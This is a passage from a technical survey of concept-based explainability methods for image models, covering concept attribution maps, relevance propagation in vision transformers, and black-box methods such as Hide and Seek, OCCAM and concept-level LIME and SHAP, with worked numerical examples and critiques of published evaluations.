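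Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their maps with Integrated Gradients on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird photographs. Scores for related concepts were strongly correlated. The correlation was 0.71 between "loop" and "curvature" for the digits, and −0.86 between "striped back" and "solid back" for the birds. The concept maps differed from ordinary heatmaps of the class score, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.25. These results show that the maps are specific to their concepts, but they don't establish whether the maps mark the right parts of the input.

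A medical example provides a better check because the right answer is known. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, using records of 171,942 patients, and took the five grades that doctors assign to tumours as concepts. The network was not given the grades, but doctors calculate them from two of its inputs, the Gleason scores. The attributions correctly ranked these two scores as the most important inputs overall.

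### Was CRAFT the first?

Fel and colleagues call CRAFT "the first concept-based explainability method which produces concept attribution maps", and specify that it does so by backpropagating concept scores with the implicit function theorem. The claim is plausible for that technique but wrong for concept attribution maps in general, because Crabbé and van der Schaar's *Concept Activation Regions* appeared the year before and already combined concepts with any attribution method. *Concept Activation Regions* doesn't claim to be first either, and cites earlier heatmaps made from concept activation vectors.

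Those heatmaps go back to at least 2019, according to the list of gradient-based work in *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025). *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2020) also used both families, making gradient and occlusion maps for the same concepts. The survey of the field in *CE-FAM* (2025) describes that method as gradient-based, although occlusion gave the 2020 paper's best results.

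The earlier methods locate concepts that a user has defined with labelled examples, and the function they explain is easy to differentiate. CRAFT's narrower but still useful contribution was to make gradient maps possible for concepts that NMF finds without labels and whose coefficients depend on one another. Black-box maps for these concepts needed no new mathematics.

### How the two kinds of map compare

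Lucieri and colleagues tested their maps on artificial images of geometric shapes, where they knew the position of every concept. They trained three networks and made maps for ten concepts, such as "star" and "ellipse". For each map they kept the strongest 2% of pixels and compared them with the true region. Occlusion recovered 68% of the region on average. SmoothGrad with squared gradients recovered 38%, and VarGrad 36%.

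The gap is large, but the two kinds of map explained different functions. The occlusion maps explained the score of a linear concept classifier. For the gradient maps, Lucieri and colleagues kept only the units with the largest weights in that classifier, positive or negative, and differentiated their activations. The formulas don't include the weights. A unit that counts against "star" could therefore highlight pixels on the map for "star", and squaring the gradients removes any remaining signs. This may be why the gradient maps often marked other shapes too. Differentiating the classifier's score would have been a fairer test.

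The images also suited occlusion. Their backgrounds were black and Lucieri and colleagues used black patches, so covering a shape outside the main figure left no trace. Even so, the occlusion maps were imprecise. Their best overlap with the true regions (shared area divided by combined area) was 26%. Together with the recall of 68%, this suggests that the maps typically marked an area about twice the size of the concept.

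The results looked similar on photographs of faces, but the comparison was only visual because the concepts' positions were not known. Occlusion maps for "bald" marked the forehead and bald areas almost perfectly, while gradient maps consistently failed. For "lipstick", the gradient maps often included the cheeks.

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*. They applied nine attribution methods to the same function, the average similarity between a transformer's token embeddings and a target vector for the concept. They then compared the resulting attribution maps with regions that people had labelled, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The table shows results for six of the methods on two models, CLIP and Llama, using concept vectors from linear classifiers. COCO is a set of everyday photographs,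 and PERSUADE is a set of argumentative essays.

| Method | CLIP, COCO | Llama, COCO | Llama, PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| FullGrad, which adds up gradients from every layer | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

Neither family of methods is consistently better. For Llama on COCO, the four black-box methods average 0.42 and the five white-box methods average 0.38. For CLIP on the same photographs, the black-box methods average 0.33 and the white-box methods average 0.37. The differences within a family are larger than these gaps. On the essays, the standard errors are as high as 0.07, so most of the differences there could be due to chance.

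Changing the target vector mattered about as much as changing the method. Goldberg and colleagues replaced the general concept vector with a local one, the average embedding of whichever tokens in the same input responded most strongly to the concept. For Llama on COCO, this raised SHAP's score from 0.49 to 0.55 and Integrated Gradients' score from 0.43 to 0.48. The local target did at least as well as the general one in 96% of the combinations of model, method, concept type and main dataset.

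On COCO, each token's similarity to the general concept vector scored 0.65 for Llama and 0.63 for CLIP, higher than any of the nine attribution methods. On Pascal, another set of photographs, LIME scored 0.71 for Llama, compared with 0.59 for direct similarity. Attribution through the network is therefore not always worth the extra computation if the aim is to match human labels.

### When the map is right and the concept is wrong

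A concept map can be faithful to the network even when it doesn't match human labels. In a kitchen photograph from Goldberg and colleagues, LIME's map for "person" also covers jars and pans. They treat this as an error, which the local target largely corrects. But photographs of kitchens often contain people, so the concept vector may respond to pans as well. If it does, the first map correctly shows what the vector responds to, and the vector itself is faulty.

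Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that such faults are common. They trained linear classifiers on a ResNet50 for 148 concepts, such as "horse". For each concept, they then trained a second classifier, replacing the real examples with images that the first had wrongly classified as containing the concept. Although none of these images contained the concept, the second classifiers reached an average accuracy of 74% on new images, compared with 81% for the originals and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Much of an ordinary concept vector may therefore represent things that tend to accompany the concept, such as fields or fences for "horse".

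A concept attribution map can expose this kind of error. In Lucieri and colleagues' face experiments, the map for "sideburns" covered whole beards, never sideburns alone, and the network often confused hats with baldness. The network's task was to tell men from women, and distinguishing between styles of facial hair helps little with that.

If a map marks an unexpected region, the user can make a second map with a method from the other family. If only one map marks the region, the cause may be noisy gradients or an unrealistic mask. If both do, the concept vector is the more likely cause, and the user should look at more images that activate it before trusting the concept's name.

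## Methods that work only with the internals

Unlike the combinations described so far, some concept methods don't let the user choose the concepts and the attribution method separately, because the calculation that defines or detects a concept also produces its map or score. ICE, Visual-TCAV, CE-FAM and Concept Relevance Propagation work this way, using feature maps, gradients or weights directly. They usually take much less computation than masking, but each depends on a particular network structure.

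### Factorising before pooling

ICE, introduced by Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, treats every grid position of every image as a separate row of the activation matrix, instead of averaging the feature maps before factorisation as CRAFT does. NMF then finds one concept bank for all positions. A new image has its own coefficients at each position, so one concept's coefficients, laid out as a grid, already form its heatmap.

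In the earlier image, the activations are (4, 4, 0) in the left half and (0, 2, 2) in the right, and the concept vectors are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The activations in the left half are exactly 4 times concept 1, and those in the right half are exactly 2 times concept 2. ICE therefore finds the same locations as Grad-CAM and occlusion without using either method.

If only average pooling and a linear layer follow, the formula for the penultimate layer applies, with each concept's coefficient averaged over the grid. If the class's weights are (1, 1, 2) and there is no constant, concept 1 contributes 2 × 2 = 4 points and concept 2 contributes 1 × 3 = 3, for a class score of 7. In a real image, the reconstruction error also contributes to the score. At earlier layers the weights change from image to image, so Zhang and colleagues average the derivatives instead, and the contributions no longer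 add up exactly to the class score.

All positions share one concept bank, so the same activations get the same concept wherever they occur. This contradicts Fel and colleagues' remark about grass at the top and bottom of an image.

The maps are as coarse as the layer's grid, but people can still recognise concepts from them. Zhang and colleagues showed participants an image with one concept highlighted and asked which of five concepts it matched. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, participants were right 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with K-means and 38% with PCA, where guessing would give 20%. The difference between NMF and K-means was not statistically significant. The study had 157 participants in nine groups, and Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 20%, which raises the averages.

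### Weighting a concept map by Integrated Gradients

*Visual-TCAV* starts from a concept that the user chooses, such as "spotted". The concept vector is the difference of means between spotted and random images, averaged over the grid to leave one number pₖ for each feature map. In a new image, the concept map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, without its negative values:

M = ReLU(Σₖ pₖ × feature mapₖ)

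The method then rescales M so that 0 is a typical level for the random images and 1 is a typical level for the concept examples. A faint map therefore means the concept is weak in this image.

Before rescaling, the map is the dot product at each position, which gave concept 2 equal scores in both halves of the earlier image. Visual-TCAV can therefore mark the wrong place when two concepts use the same feature maps.

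To find out how much the concept contributes to a class, Visual-TCAV applies Integrated Gradients to the second half of the network, from all-zero feature maps to the actual ones. Each activation gets a score for the class. Visual-TCAV adds up these scores, weighting each by how strongly its feature map belongs to the concept and how strongly the concept appears at that position:

contribution = Σ over positions [ M × Σₖ pₖ × IGₖ ]

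In this formula, pₖ is also on a scale from 0 to 1, with negative values set to zero.

Suppose an image has two positions and two feature maps, and the scores for "dalmatian" are (0.3, 0) on the left and (0.1, 0.2) on the right. "Spotted" has weights of (1, 0.5) and map values of 1 on the left and 0.2 on the right. Its contribution is 1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.34. A second concept, "short fur", with weights of (1, 0.2) and the same map values, would contribute about 0.33. The two contributions would total 0.67, more than the 0.6 scored by all the activations. Both include the first feature map's scores, so they don't add up to the prediction.

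Occlusion could score the same activations, but the last grid of a ResNet50 has 100,352 of them, and each would need its own run of h. Integrated Gradients needs 300 runs with gradients, and the same results can be used for every concept. Explaining one image at seven layers takes one to two minutes on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card.

The main test of the *Visual-TCAV* scores used five small networks trained to classify cucumbers, taxis and zebras. The share of training pictures marked with a coloured letter for their class ranged from 0% to 100% across the networks. A drop in accuracy on test pictures with the wrong letters showed that a network relied on the letters instead of the objects. The Visual-TCAV scores largely followed these changes in accuracy. TCAV scores for the objects were almost the same in four of the five networks, because they count only the signs of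 the derivatives.

In the same test, the networks mostly ignored the letter Z and recognised zebras by the absence of C and T. Visual-TCAV correctly gave Z a score near zero in the network trained only on pictures with letters, but it can't show that a missing C or T mattered. With more than two classes, it discards negative attributions.

### A branch that imitates a vision-language model

With *CE-FAM* the user can name a concept in words instead of collecting examples. The method attaches a small extra network, or branch, to the classifier. The branch receives the average of each feature map from several layers and learns to reproduce the embedding that CLIP, a vision-language model, produces for the same image. CLIP places images and texts in one space, so the branch can score any phrase t:

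Sₜ = q(z) · T(t)

where z contains the averaged feature maps, q is the branch and T is CLIP's text encoder. Training needs images but no concept labels.

CE-FAM makes the map for "blue feather" with Grad-CAM, using Sₜ in place of the class score. Each layer gives its own map, and CE-FAM chooses one by masking. Within each layer, it ranks the channels by gradient times value, then replaces about the top 20, one after another, with the layer's average value. It keeps the map from the layer where this lowers Sₜ the most. To score the concept's contribution, it masks channels in the same way and measures how much the class probability falls.

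The contribution score therefore measures the effect of perturbing channels that gradients have selected. A user could apply RISE to Sₜ and get a map of "blue feather", since Sₜ is a function of the image. But RISE wouldn't rank the channels, and the contribution score depends on that ranking.

The masking can credit one concept with another's effect. If "blue" and "feather" use the same channels, masking those channels removes both concepts, and each is credited with the whole drop in the class probability. The choice of channels also depends on the branch, which may detect details that the classifier ignores.

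The *CE-FAM* evaluation compared its maps with regions that people had outlined. A random map scores 0, an ideal map scores 1, and a map above 0.5 counts as a hit. On a ResNet50, CE-FAM's first-choice map was a hit 15% of the time, compared with 11% and 5% for two methods that assign each concept to a single channel. On a vision transformer, the figures were 19%, 1% and 2%. Combining channels clearly helps, particularly in the transformer, but most of CE-FAM's first-choice maps were still not hits.

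The contributions were not tested this way because their true values are unknown. The best evidence for them is one photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue bird, which the ResNet50 labelled "goldfinch". CE-FAM gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and masking the yellow regions of the photograph corrected the label.

### Passing relevance through chosen channels

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) needs no extraction step, labelled examples or extra network. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) usually treat each channel of a layer as a concept, so the concept bank W is the identity matrix and the reconstruction error is zero. But a concept may be spread over several channels, or a channel may respond to several things.

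CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards as relevance. If unit i has activation aᵢ and sends aᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j, it receives this share of j's relevance Rⱼ:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ ] × Rⱼ

The shares add up to Rⱼ, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. At the chosen layer, CRP also sets the relevance of every channel to zero except those the user has selected, then continues to the pixels. The result is a map for the selected concept, and its values sum to that concept's contribution to the class.

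Suppose a picture has two regions, "body" with value 3 and "head" with value 1. The "fur" channel adds them to get 4, and the "eye" channel doubles the head's value to get 2. The score for "dog" is 1.5 × fur + 2 × eye = 10, so fur receives 6 points of relevance and eye receives 4.

| Map | Body | Head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP, fur only | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| CRP, eye only | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary LRP | 4.5 | 5.5 | 10 |

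The ordinary map is strongest at the head, although fur contributes more to the score. Achtibat and colleagues found the same effect in a photograph of a dog. The eye concept had less total relevance, but that relevance was concentrated on a few pixels, so the eye dominated the heatmap.

Selecting several channels in one layer adds their maps, while selecting channels in different layers keeps only the relevance that passes through a selected channel in each, which shows how one concept depends on simpler ones. In a VGG-16 network's prediction of "bee eater", a channel for animals on branches depended on lower-layer channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

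### Why masking can't produce a CRP map

A CRP map depends on the class as well as the concept. Suppose the fur channel responds equally to a dog and a rug, but later layers use only its response to the dog. Masking pixels and measuring the channel's response would mark both the dog and the rug, while CRP would mark only the dog. No black-box method can reproduce CRP's scores in general, because they are defined by LRP's rules, which divide relevance according to the network's weights.

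A user who can edit activations can still answer a similar question by covering part of the image, copying only the resulting fur activations into a run on the original image, and recording the class score. In the example, covering the body lowers fur from 4 to 1 and the score from 10 to 5.5, a fall of 4.5. Covering the head lowers the score by 1.5. Both falls match the CRP map because the network is linear. In a deep network they generally wouldn't match, and they may not sum to any particular total. A detailed map would also take thousands of runs, whereas CRP needs roughly one backward pass.

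The method is fast, but its scores depend on the rules it uses. If two inputs send 5 and −4 to a unit, their sum is 1, so dividing one point of relevance in proportion gives them shares of 5 and −4. Achtibat and colleagues stabilise such cases with modified rules that differ between layers, and another choice of rules would give other scores.

### What CRP adds for the user

Achtibat and colleagues name a channel using images in which it was most relevant to a class, rather than those in which it was most active. The difference matters for channels with similar activations. In one VGG-16, a group of channels all responded to buttons. For the class "remote control", the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed.

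CRP also showed that the network used watermarks to recognise safes, because many of ImageNet's photos of safes have them. When Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another, they found that the watermark helped but wasn't decisive. One of the channels also detected a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs, so removing it could harm correct predictions.

Achtibat and colleagues ran a user study in which people judged from explanations whether a thick black border affected a network's prediction. They trained one network that relied on the border and one that didn't, and assigned 25 people to each of five explanation methods. The table shows the correct answers for three of the methods.

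| Explanation | Border mattered | Border didn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. The advantage is large, but only the CRP group saw example images, so the effect of the images can't be separated from that of the maps. Participants also knew which flaw to look for, making the task easier than finding an unknown one. They rated CRP the least clear of the five methods. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, although they did little better than chance.

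The four methods differ in the access and the amount of computation they need. The last column gives the approximate number of runs for 25 concepts in one image.

| Method | Access | Networks | Do the scores add up? | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | activations; final-layer weights for scores | convolutional, with non-negative activations | yes, with a remainder, at the last layer | 1 forward |
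| Visual-TCAV | activations, editing, gradients of h | convolutional | no | 300 through h, with gradients |
| CE-FAM | activations, editing, gradients, a trained branch | convolutional; vision transformers | no | 25 backward, 500 masked |
| CRP | all weights, with a rule for each type of layer | convolutional; others with suitable rules | yes, if the rules conserve relevance | 1 backward for the scores, 25 partial ones for the maps |

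### Relevance propagation in vision transformers

Transformers contain two operations that the basic LRP rule doesn't cover. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) identifies them as normalisation and the multiplication of two computed values.

In attention, the network multiplies a value from each image patch by an attention weight. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, the product is 2. Gradient times input assigns 2 to each factor, so the total is 4, twice the product. AttnLRP, an extension of LRP for transformers, assigns 1 to each factor. It then passes the weight's share back through the softmax that produced the weight, as *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes. A simpler variant, CP-LRP, treats the weight as a constant and assigns the full 2 to the value. Its map can show which patches supplied the content, but not why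 the network attended to them.

Normalisation causes the opposite problem. If y = x₁/(x₁ + x₂) and the inputs are 3 and 1, the output is 0.75, but gradient times input gives the two inputs +0.1875 and −0.1875, which add up to zero. This happens in any operation whose output stays the same when all its inputs double. AttnLRP avoids the problem by passing relevance directly from each normalised value to the corresponding input.

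Many newer vision transformers also merge patches or restrict attention to small windows. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found in *HiLRP* that AttnLRP fails on such networks because it has no rules for some of their operations. Software uses raw gradients where a rule is missing. In five networks, relevance either disappeared or grew several times too large. The maps still passed tests of whether they located the object, because a map can have its highest scores on the object even if its total is wrong. Checking that the scores add up to the class score before trusting a map can reveal these errors.

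HiLRP reduces attention and patch merging to linear maps, products, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements, with one rule for each that conserves relevance. On EfficientViT, its brightest pixel fell on the object in 97% of cases, compared with 55% for competing methods. That figure is weak evidence, because Nishankar and colleagues also report that a fixed blob in the middle of the image does extremely well on this test when objects are large and centred. The better argument for HiLRP is conservation, which they prove and check numerically. HiLRP doesn't cover hybrids such as MobileViT.

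*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) applies relevance propagation to concepts in DINOv3, a vision transformer. CP-LRP conserved relevance substantially better in this model than the full AttnLRP rules did. The paper's concept classifier compares an image with labelled training images, and each comparison starts its own backward pass. The resulting maps were often nearly the same except for their sign, which changed with the concept label, and such maps give little information about what distinguishes one comparison from another.

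*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) introduces GradSkip, a method for transformers that needs less than a fourteenth of the computation of the best earlier methods tested. GradSkip is harder to extend to concepts because it keeps one score per image patch and none per channel, so CRP's mask has no channel scores to select.

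A transformer's concepts can also be scored without relevance propagation, by using attribution patching, which estimates the effect of changing a component from gradients. Dreyer, Hufe and Berend (2025), in *From What to How*, apply it to concepts extracted from CLIP with sparse autoencoders. A user could instead measure the effect directly by editing the component, so the choice between white-box and black-box methods arises here too. Dreyer and colleagues found hundreds of components with unexpected influence, including some linked to words with several meanings and to text visible in the images.

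## Explaining image models whose internals are closed

A user who can only query a model has to get the concepts from people or from other models. The user can then test those concepts by editing images, or by comparing the model's outputs across many unedited images.

### Hiding a concept in the image

Hide and Seek needs a list of concept names, a collection of unlabelled images and SigLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors. Suppose the user wants to know how much "smiling" matters to a classifier that labels faces "male". Tokas and Nair first use SigLIP to encode the concept's name in several phrasings, then average the resulting vectors. SigLIP places texts and images in different regions of its vector space, so they also subtract the average vector of a large set of unrelated words, which leaves a vector closer to the concept's own direction.

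They then make the listed concepts' vectors perpendicular to one another, so that "bald" and "male" don't retrieve the same pictures. If two vectors are 60° apart, each turns by 15°. Vectors for near-synonyms turn much further. If "dog" and "canine" are 18° apart, each turns by 36°, and the difference between the two words then makes up half of each vector's squared length, up from about 2%. Tokas and Nair advise against supplying such pairs. Adding a name to the list can also change the scores of the concepts already on it.

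Next, Hide and Seek ranks the images by their cosine similarity to the concept vector and keeps the top 50. This only works if the collection includes images that show the concept. In one set of closely cropped faces, for example, baldness, hats and necklaces were often outside the frame. Tokas and Nair suggest checking the 50 images and removing any that don't show the concept.

To find the concept within an image, SigLIP splits the image into square patches and compares each patch with the concept vector. Hide and Seek hides the patches whose similarity exceeds

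τ = μ + 1.5σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities. This selects about 7% of the patches, or 13 in a grid of 14 by 14. The main text computes μ and σ from a single image, while the appendix pools all the images retrieved for the concept. With a threshold for each image, every image loses roughly the same area, whether the concept is an earring or a full beard, and even if the concept is absent. With a pooled threshold, an image with a large beard can lose more patches and an image without one can lose none.

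Hide and Seek fills the selected patches and sends both versions to the closed model M. The concept's score for one image is

M(x) − M(masked x)

If the probability of "male" falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the score is 0.1. To score the whole dataset, Tokas and Nair average the individual scores over the 50 images, leaving out those where the masking failed, and divide the average by the standard deviation of those scores.

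Dividing by the standard deviation lowers the rank of concepts that SigLIP represents badly, but it also penalises concepts whose effect really varies between images. Suppose one concept lowers the probability by 0.5 in half the images and by nothing in the rest. Its mean and standard deviation are both 0.25, so its final score is 1. A concept that lowers the probability by about 0.04 in every image, with a standard deviation of 0.01, scores 4. Tokas and Nair tell users to compare ranks instead of values, but here the second concept ranks higher even though its average effect is smaller.

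SigLIP does most of the computation, so the closed model only has to process 100 images per concept. In a timing test on a consumer graphics card, the whole procedure took 349 seconds, of which only 11 depended on the model under study. Explaining a second model with the same images and concepts would take only those 11 seconds.

### Captions and crop fields

The closed model doesn't have to be a classifier, as long as the user can turn its output into a number. For the ten captioning systems, Tokas and Nair subtracted the total probability of female words in a caption from that of male words, then measured how this difference changed when they hid each of 79 kinds of object. For each system, they listed the 20 objects that pushed captions most strongly towards male words and the 20 that pushed most strongly towards female words. "Tie" was on the male list for nine systems and "toaster" for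 eight. "Cake" was on the female list for seven, but in GPT-4o it pushed captions towards male words.

By chance, an object would be on a given list for an average of 2.5 of the ten systems. If the systems' rankings were unrelated, one or two objects in each direction would be listed for at least six systems, so the results for ties and toasters are much stronger evidence than those for bottles and umbrellas, which were listed for six. But the appendix describes the counts for "tie" and "cake" as the number of systems that agree on the direction of the effect. If that is what the counts mean, about 14 of the 79 objects would reach seven by chance, and the result for "cake" would be unremarkable.

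Tokas and Nair also ignored captions without gendered words. If hiding a tie changes "a man in a tie" to "a person in a shirt", that pair of captions is apparently left out of the average, even though the tie affected the caption.

Tokas and Nair also applied Hide and Seek to PRUE, a model that outlines crop fields from two satellite images of the same place, one taken in planting season and one at harvest. Hiding "complex cultivation" in either image had almost no effect, but hiding it in both had a large effect. The two images are therefore redundant for this concept, like "wheel" and "headlight" in the earlier example. Tokas and Nair conclude that PRUE has learned that these fields look different in the two seasons, but the result shows only that PRUE needs the concept to be visible in just one image.

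Tokas and Nair exclude concepts without a location. They also warn that SigLIP gives some distinct concepts similar vectors, and that making the vectors perpendicular can't always separate them.

### How the fill changes a score

Hide and Seek has seven ways of filling the hidden patches: blurring them, painting them black, white or the average colour of ImageNet photographs, replacing each colour with its opposite hue, adding noise in place of the content, and blurring that noise. Tokas and Nair don't report separate scores for each, so the following illustration uses an invented classifier. Its probability for "crow" depends on how dark the bird's plumage is and whether it has the texture of feathers, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

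P = 0.1 + 0.6 × darkness + 0.2 × feathers

In the original photograph, darkness is 0.9 and feathers is 1, so P is 0.84.

| Fill (illustrative numbers) | Darkness | Feathers | P after filling | Score for "plumage" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite hue | 0.90 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Black | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Noise | 0.97 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Blurred noise | 0.97 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Blur | 0.90 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
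| Average ImageNet colour | 0.55 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| White | 0.00 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.74 |

The score ranges from 0 to 0.74 even though the classifier and the photograph are the same in every row. If hiding the beak lowered P by 0.3 whichever fill was used, "beak" would rank above "plumage" with five of the fills and below it with the other two.

The noise fills are nearly as dark as the black one because Tokas and Nair draw the noise around a mean of 0, which is black, and set negative values to 0. The average pixel value is about 8 out of 255. Three of the seven fills therefore hide dark concepts poorly.

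Hide and Seek chooses a fill for each image by checking how SigLIP's image vector φ changes. It picks the fill for which the change

φ(x) − φ(masked x)

points most nearly in the direction of the concept vector. Only the direction counts. Suppose the concept vector is (1, 0). A fill that changes the image vector by (0.1, 0) gets a perfect similarity of 1, while one that changes it by (0.9, 0.3) gets 0.95. Hide and Seek would choose the first fill, although the second removes nine times as much of the concept.

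The choice of fill also depends on SigLIP, which may respond to colour and texture differently from the closed model. Because each image can have its own fill, a single ranking may combine scores measured with different fills. A user can repeat the measurement with black, white and blurred patches, which takes a few more queries per image, and rely only on rankings that hold for all three.

### Removing objects by inpainting

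OCCAM doesn't need a list of concepts. Gemma 3 looks at each image and proposes concepts, for example "eye", "beak", "feathers" and "macaw". SAM 3 outlines each one, and OCCAM discards any concept that SAM 3 can't find. LaMa, an inpainting model, then replaces the outlined region with content that fits its surroundings. The score of concept i is the fall in the probability of the class ŷ that the classifier originally predicted:

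sᵢ = f_ŷ(x) − f_ŷ(x without concept i)

OCCAM removes each concept separately from the original image, so an image with six concepts needs seven queries. Like occlusion, it can miss concepts that substitute for each other.

Inpainting avoids the hard edges and flat colours of simpler fills. Russo and colleagues compared the original and edited images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ statistically. They found values of 0.76 and 1.20 on two datasets and concluded that flaws in the inpainting don't explain the falls in probability. But the distance describes whole sets of images, and most of their pixels are unchanged, so the classifier may still have reacted to a flaw in a particular image.

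Inpainting can also restore the concept it was meant to remove. If SAM 3 outlines a single tree in a forest, the most natural filling is more trees. The score for "tree" would then be close to zero even if the classifier relied on trees.

The scores also depend heavily on the size of the region removed. In Russo and colleagues' example for the class "macaw", removing the concepts "parrot", "macaw" and "plumage" caused very large falls, while removing "beak" and "eye" caused small ones. A summary generated by a language model stated that the classifier doesn't rely mainly on the shape of the beak or eye. That may be true, but removing the "parrot" also removes the beak and eye. The large scores mostly confirm that the classifier needs the bird to be visible in the image.

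Dividing each score by its region's area, as Russo and colleagues do in a later experiment, can reverse the ranking. Suppose removing the whole bird lowers the probability by 0.9 and removing the beak lowers it by 0.1. If the bird fills 40% of the image and the beak 2%, the beak has more than twice the effect per unit of area. Dividing by area therefore replaces a bias towards large regions with one towards small regions that share in the effect of a larger object.

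Allowing any word as a concept creates another difficulty. Russo and colleagues report that "youth" was one of the main concepts SigLIP used to recognise volleyball pictures. A segmentation model can presumably mark "youth" only by outlining a young person, and removing that person also removes a player, the sports clothes and perhaps the ball. The score would indeed fall, but it would be wrong to attribute the fall to "youth".

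OCCAM stores every removal in a database that links images, classes and concepts, so a user can look up the average effect of a concept on a class. A language model can query this database to write a report on each class. In a test with five classes, 30 people gave these reports an average of 4.70 out of 5, compared with 4.55 for reports based on plain-text summaries of the same measurements. The difference is small, and the raters judged how well the reports matched a set of images, so their ratings are weak evidence of how well the reports matched the classifier.

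### Concepts as the features of LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP normally hide patches of pixels, but both can use concepts instead. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Attribution*, describe a framework called UnCLE that makes this change without altering either algorithm. For an image with k concepts, a list b of zeros and ones states which concepts an edited version should contain. A generative model c produces the image c(b), and the closed model f scores it. LIME then fits

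f(c(b)) ≈ w₀ + w₁b₁ + … + wₖbₖ

and uses the weights as importance scores. Kernel SHAP fits the same equation but weights the edited images so that the result approximates Shapley values.

These methods can detect redundancy that OCCAM misses because the edited images contain different combinations of concepts. Suppose a closed model gives the following hypothetical probabilities for "pickup truck".

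| Cargo bed | Wheels | Probability of "pickup truck" |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.90 |
| present | removed | 0.85 |
| removed | present | 0.80 |
| removed | removed | 0.10 |

Removing one concept at a time gives 0.10 for the bed and 0.05 for the wheels, while the Shapley values are 0.425 and 0.375.

UnCLE also works with two methods that return rules. Anchors looks for a sufficient condition, a set of concepts whose presence keeps the prediction the same. LORE also looks for counterfactuals, changes that would lead to a different prediction. In the example, Anchors could show that a cargo bed is enough for "pickup truck", and LORE could show that the label changes if both parts disappear. These rules describe the "either one is enough" pattern more directly than two similar Shapley values do.

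Liu and colleagues find concepts in images with an earlier version of SAM, then use a diffusion model to fill the selected region with new content. According to an object detector, 98.1% of the edited images contained the objects they were meant to include and none they were meant to leave out. This check doesn't show that the rest of the image stayed the same. If the diffusion model removes a child and also darkens the background, the explanation will attribute the effect of both changes to the child.

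LIME's explanations did better in a deletion test when the features were concepts instead of ordinary patches. When Liu and colleagues removed the features LIME had ranked highest, the probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 0.164 more with concepts than with patches. Some of the improvement could come from hiding a larger area, because they removed the same percentage of features in both cases and an object may cover more of the image than a patch.

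In a user study, 18 graduate students saw a classifier's prediction for an image and an explanation of it, then judged whether the classifier would give edited versions of the image the same label. When they answered yes, they were right 72% of the time with concept-based Anchors and 64% with an earlier method that gives concepts importance scores. When they had to say whether the label would change, they were right 97% of the time with LORE and 83% with the earlier method. The study tested people on the same kind of edits that UnCLE had used to build its explanations, so they could do worse on new photographs.

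The generative model must produce every version of the image that LIME or SHAP samples, which takes time. Liu and colleagues found that their explanations were less faithful than those of other methods when computing time was very short, but more faithful when it was longer.

### Counting instead of editing

A user can avoid edited images altogether by comparing the closed model's predictions with concept labels. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, define h(x) as 1 if the model predicts the class and −1 if it doesn't. Likewise, c(x) is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, with values in between for uncertain cases. They require any measure M of the concept's influence to satisfy three axioms:

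- Linearity: M is a sum with one term per image, which depends only on that image's prediction, concept label and probability of occurring.
- Recursivity: replacing an image with two that have the same labels and share its probability leaves M unchanged.
- Similarity: an image adds more to M the closer h(x) and c(x) are.

It follows from linearity and recursivity that M has the form

M = Σ p(x) × s(h(x), c(x))

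where p(x) is the image's probability. The similarity axiom leaves the choice of s open, and Feng and colleagues propose three measures. For an example with invented numbers, take 100 photographs, 40 of which a closed model labels "St Bernard".

| | Grass | No grass |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "St Bernard" | 36 | 4 |
| Labelled something else | 24 | 36 |

| Measure | Formula | Value for "grass" |
|---|---|---|
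| Symmetric | average of h(x) × c(x) | 0.44 |
| Class-conditioned | average of c(x) where h(x) = 1 | 0.8 |
| Concept-conditioned | average of h(x) where c(x) = 1 | 0.2 |

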